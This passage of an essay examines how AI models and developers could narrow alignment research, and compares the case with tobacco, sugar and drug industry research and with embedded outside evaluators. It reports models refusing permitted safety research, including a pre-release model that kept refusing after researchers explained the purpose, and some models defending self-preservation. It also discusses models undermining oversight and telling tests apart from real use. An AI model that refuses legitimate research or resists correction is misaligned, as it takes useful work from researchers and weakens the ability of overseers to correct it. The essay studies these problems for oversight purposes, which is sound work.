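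The two models gave several reasons. Some were defences of the behaviour that the researchers wanted to reduce, such as that self-preservation could sometimes be valid or that models should be able to report wrongdoing. Others were that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself, or that changes to a product needed human approval. These last two concern who should be in charge, and many safety researchers would agree with them.

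These refusals are probably more common in the tests than in ordinary work, because the institute picked research aims that had already provoked unusual behaviour in earlier versions of the models. But the institute's staff also met two refusals in their own work. Sonnet 4.5 wouldn't help to format text that described the test scenarios, or help with a project to make models report that they were in real use when they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help with the project after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused.

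In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues found refusal rates close to zero for two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and a preview of Claude Opus 4.7, though both sometimes completed only part of a task. The institute had changed its test set-up, so the difference from earlier results may not be due entirely to the models.

An open refusal is fairly easy to deal with, because the researcher knows about it and can explain the purpose, use another model or do the work by hand. But each of these takes time. If the best available models all refused to help with the same line of research, that research would take longer than other work, and some people would choose an easier project.

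### Whose choice is it?

When AI systems do research, the agenda could narrow because of a system's own preferences, because of its developer's decisions about training, or without anyone intending it.

A system can have a preference in the sense that it consistently favours some research aims over others, whether or not it has feelings. The refusals are good evidence of such preferences, because they depended more on the aim of the research than on anything else the institute varied.

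But a model's preferences come from its training, which its developer controls. If refusals did fall from frequent to almost none within a few versions of Claude, training is the most likely reason. Neither of the institute's studies shows that Anthropic meant to produce the refusals or to remove them. They may have been a side effect of teaching the models to be cautious. Still, a developer that can make its models willing to help with a kind of research could presumably make them unwilling too. This would be more direct than industrial selection, in which a sponsor has to find researchers who already suit it. If many outside scientists relied on the same model, the developer's choice would affect their research as well as the developer's own research.

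The agents that kept proposing the same fix for sycophancy need a different explanation, because nobody had an obvious interest in that method, and the agents changed methods on two other faults when an alternative scored better. They were following the published research and the score they had been given. Simply counting the methods they tried would reveal this kind of narrowing, which someone looking only for a hidden preference or a company's motive would miss. Counting the questions they left out would be harder, because someone would first have to list questions that didn't come from the agents or the existing benchmarks.

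## Which lessons from the three industries carry over to AI research?

Most of the conditions that let sponsors steer research on tobacco, sugar and drugs also apply to AI developers. They apply less clearly to AI systems, which control no budgets and may have no stake in the results of most studies. AI research also differs from the older cases in important ways, only some of which are reassuring.

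### Five conditions

In all three industries, the sponsor had a stake in the answer and some control over what got funded. Researchers could defend several methods, so the sponsor could favour one without asking anyone to cheat. Readers couldn't see which studies were missing, and mistakes took years to discover.

| Condition | Tobacco, sugar and drugs | AI developer | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
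| Stake in the answer | Strong | Strong, but some bad news helps it fix the product | Unclear, though some models refused work aimed at changing a model's values |
| Control over what is funded | Large, but public funders also paid for research | Very large for its own models, since it also controls access | None over budgets, some over the next experiment |
| Several defensible methods | Yes, such as heart rhythm or survival | Yes, such as short tests or long ones | Yes, but copies of one model tend to pick the same one |
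| Readers can't see the gaps | Yes, until lawsuits or archives opened the files | Yes, since most internal research is private | Yes, unless outsiders can read its records |
| Slow feedback | Years or decades | Fast for obvious faults, slow for subtle ones | Possibly none before release |

Not all five conditions are necessary. The sugar industry got its wording into the government's tooth decay programme by giving advice, without paying for the programme. An AI system that drafts research plans could have a similar influence without controlling any money.

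### Reasons for optimism, and their limits

A cigarette that causes cancer in thirty years still sells today, but a model that deletes a customer's files is a bad product, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Cigarette makers responded to the evidence on lung cancer with a newspaper advertisement. After a series of incidents in 2026 in which models misbehaved, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

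This incentive applies only to failures that somebody notices and traces to the model. If a chatbot makes lonely people slightly lonelier, few of them will know, and the developer may even gain from the extra use. The developer's incentives in studying loneliness are therefore much closer to Coca-Cola's.

AI research can also leave a far more complete record than human research. A company can store every instruction, program and abandoned experiment, so an auditor could find the moment when an agent dropped an inconvenient line of research. Historians had to piece together the end of the sugar industry's rat study from surviving letters. However, the company owns the logs, and the logs won't include questions that neither the staff nor the agents thought of.

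Cheap AI labour could do some of the research that no sponsor wants to pay for. A charity that could never afford a drug trial might afford a few thousand hours of an agent's time, if the developer gave it access to the model. But Anthropic's automated researchers worked only on faults they could measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical paper on that project, also acknowledges that the researchers didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would need to know before relying on them.

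Two other differences make AI research more vulnerable. The tobacco council's roughly 1,200 grantees at least thought separately, but one AI model may do much of a field's work and repeat the same oversight throughout. And if researchers neglect a question about a model, they may discover the problem only after release, possibly through a serious accident.

### A hundred correct studies

Suppose a developer wants to let a new model work alone for 40 hours at a time on a customer's computers. The developer's evidence is a hundred studies. Each study gives the model 1,000 tasks of about ten minutes, ranging from bookkeeping to programming, and checks whether the model breaks its instructions. It never does, and every study is correct.

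If a large number of independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. For 100,000 tasks, that is 0.003%. A 40-hour job is as long as 240 of these tasks, so if the risk builds up evenly over time, fewer than about 0.7% of the long jobs should fail. The developer finds this acceptable and approves the model.

But the risk may not build up evenly. After 30 hours the model may have lost track of an early instruction, met an obstacle it can't get past within the rules, or come across a password that no ten-minute task would have turned up. All hundred studies would have produced the same results even if the true failure rate for long jobs were 5%.

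Here all hundred studies are correct, so an auditor who checks each one will pass them all. Running ten times as many short tasks would lower the calculated limit from 0.7% to 0.07% and make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. Checking each study can still find real problems in other cases, such as a scoring error that affects twenty studies. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being examined can tell it is in a test.

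Listing the length of the tasks in each study would take a few minutes and reveal the gap. Filling it needn't take much computing. If 5% of long jobs go wrong, a trial of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Those 60 jobs would take 2,400 hours of model time, about a seventh of what the short tasks took. But the first complete result would take nearly two days, and someone would have to read much longer records to spot a failure.

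Bowkis and colleagues mention a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A map of this case ought to show that all hundred studies assume long tasks are like short ones. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check more easily. That would leave people with less to check, but the new studies would still be about short tasks, however well the agent condensed the original hundred.

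They also propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. The same exercise could test for missing research if the first team removed every study of some important question and the second had to notice the gap.

AI testing has already had a similar blind spot. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

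### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of the non-profit METR were getting "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish some safety-relevant material because it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators are supposed to examine that material and publish their conclusions.

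The six METR employees have access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This should let them look beyond the documents the company chooses to share. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls into them.

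*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic did heavily redact METR's later assessment of AI's role in the company's research, for which METR had much more access. The power to veto is therefore a poor guide to how much readers get to see. The earlier reviewers probably had less material that the company wanted to keep from competitors.

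METR was allowed to disclose that these redactions had happened, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which is believable, but outsiders can't check it.

The evaluators can also disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is good evidence of editorial independence but weaker evidence of an independent agenda, because the review addressed a question that Anthropic had already raised in its own report.

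### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, each with its own subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

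Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, during training, testing and use inside the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

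Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant further access, and may request redactions. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

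Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise from internal use, long before a model's release.

The most promising term is that Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined, so readers will see what an evaluator wanted to examine and couldn't. Apollo will likewise list the questions it couldn't assess. Readers of the tobacco and sugar research had no comparable disclosures.

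Critics want evaluators to have much more access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. She values such interviews because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

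The companies still choose their evaluators. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Reuters reports that developers and evaluators have also discussed a rule against evaluators working inside two companies at once. The rule might protect trade secrets, but it would make it harder to notice when one company neglects a question its rivals study. METR showed that such comparisons are possible with a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

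Even evaluators with full access leave the agenda to the company if they only verify its public claims about safety. Cotra argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to develop their own hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can disagree with their judgement.

### Who pays for independent alignment research?

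An evaluator inside a company still needs the company's permission, so some researchers need funding and research questions from elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for outside research. Its backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in 2026, bringing the fund to about £27 million, which is less than the cost of CATIE, a single trial of antipsychotic drugs.

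The institute, not the companies, runs the fund and sets its research agenda. This is a real safeguard, but a fund that hopes for further donations may hesitate to displease its donors. The arrangement resembles the Health Effects Institute, with one difference. Car makers and their regulator wanted different answers, while AI companies and governments can share an interest in rapid progress. Both may be reluctant to ask whether a kind of system should be built at all. A fund for alignment also has little reason to pay for studies of lonely chatbot users.

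How the fund chooses projects also matters. AI agents make papers cheap to produce, so a funder that rewarded total output, like the one in Holman and Bruner's simulation, would now favour whoever has the most computing power.

A compulsory levy on developers would be more secure than donations, because a company couldn't withdraw its money after an unwelcome result. Governments could also pay evaluators directly. Anthropic has promised a proposal on this by 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes.

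### Could someone else choose the questions?

A more ambitious remedy would separate choosing the questions from doing the research. An outside body would write the questions, the developer would provide access and computing power, and independent researchers or AI agents would do the work.

This would probably work best for decisions about release, because a model's planned use indicates what needs testing. In the example of the hundred studies, the outside body would only have needed to request tests on jobs as long as the ones the model was going to do. Unless the law said otherwise, a developer that refused could still release the model, but its evidence would have a visible gap.

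The body would need good information from inside the company. An engineer who has seen a model behave strangely after a certain kind of training may know which study to run, while outsiders may not know about the behavior. Employees would therefore need a safe way to suggest questions without going through their managers.

It would also have to check that the researchers answered the question it had set. An agent asked about 40-hour jobs might gradually turn to ten-minute ones because they give clearer scores more quickly. Complete logs would be very useful here because they could show where the question changed.

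The separation would do more harm than good in exploratory research. Scientists often find the best question halfway through an experiment, and METR's freedom to follow up whatever looks odd in a training run is one of the better features of its agreement with OpenAI. Outside bodies could set a minimum list of questions and leave researchers free to go beyond it. They should not draft that list with the same model that will do the research, because the list and the research might then have the same gaps.
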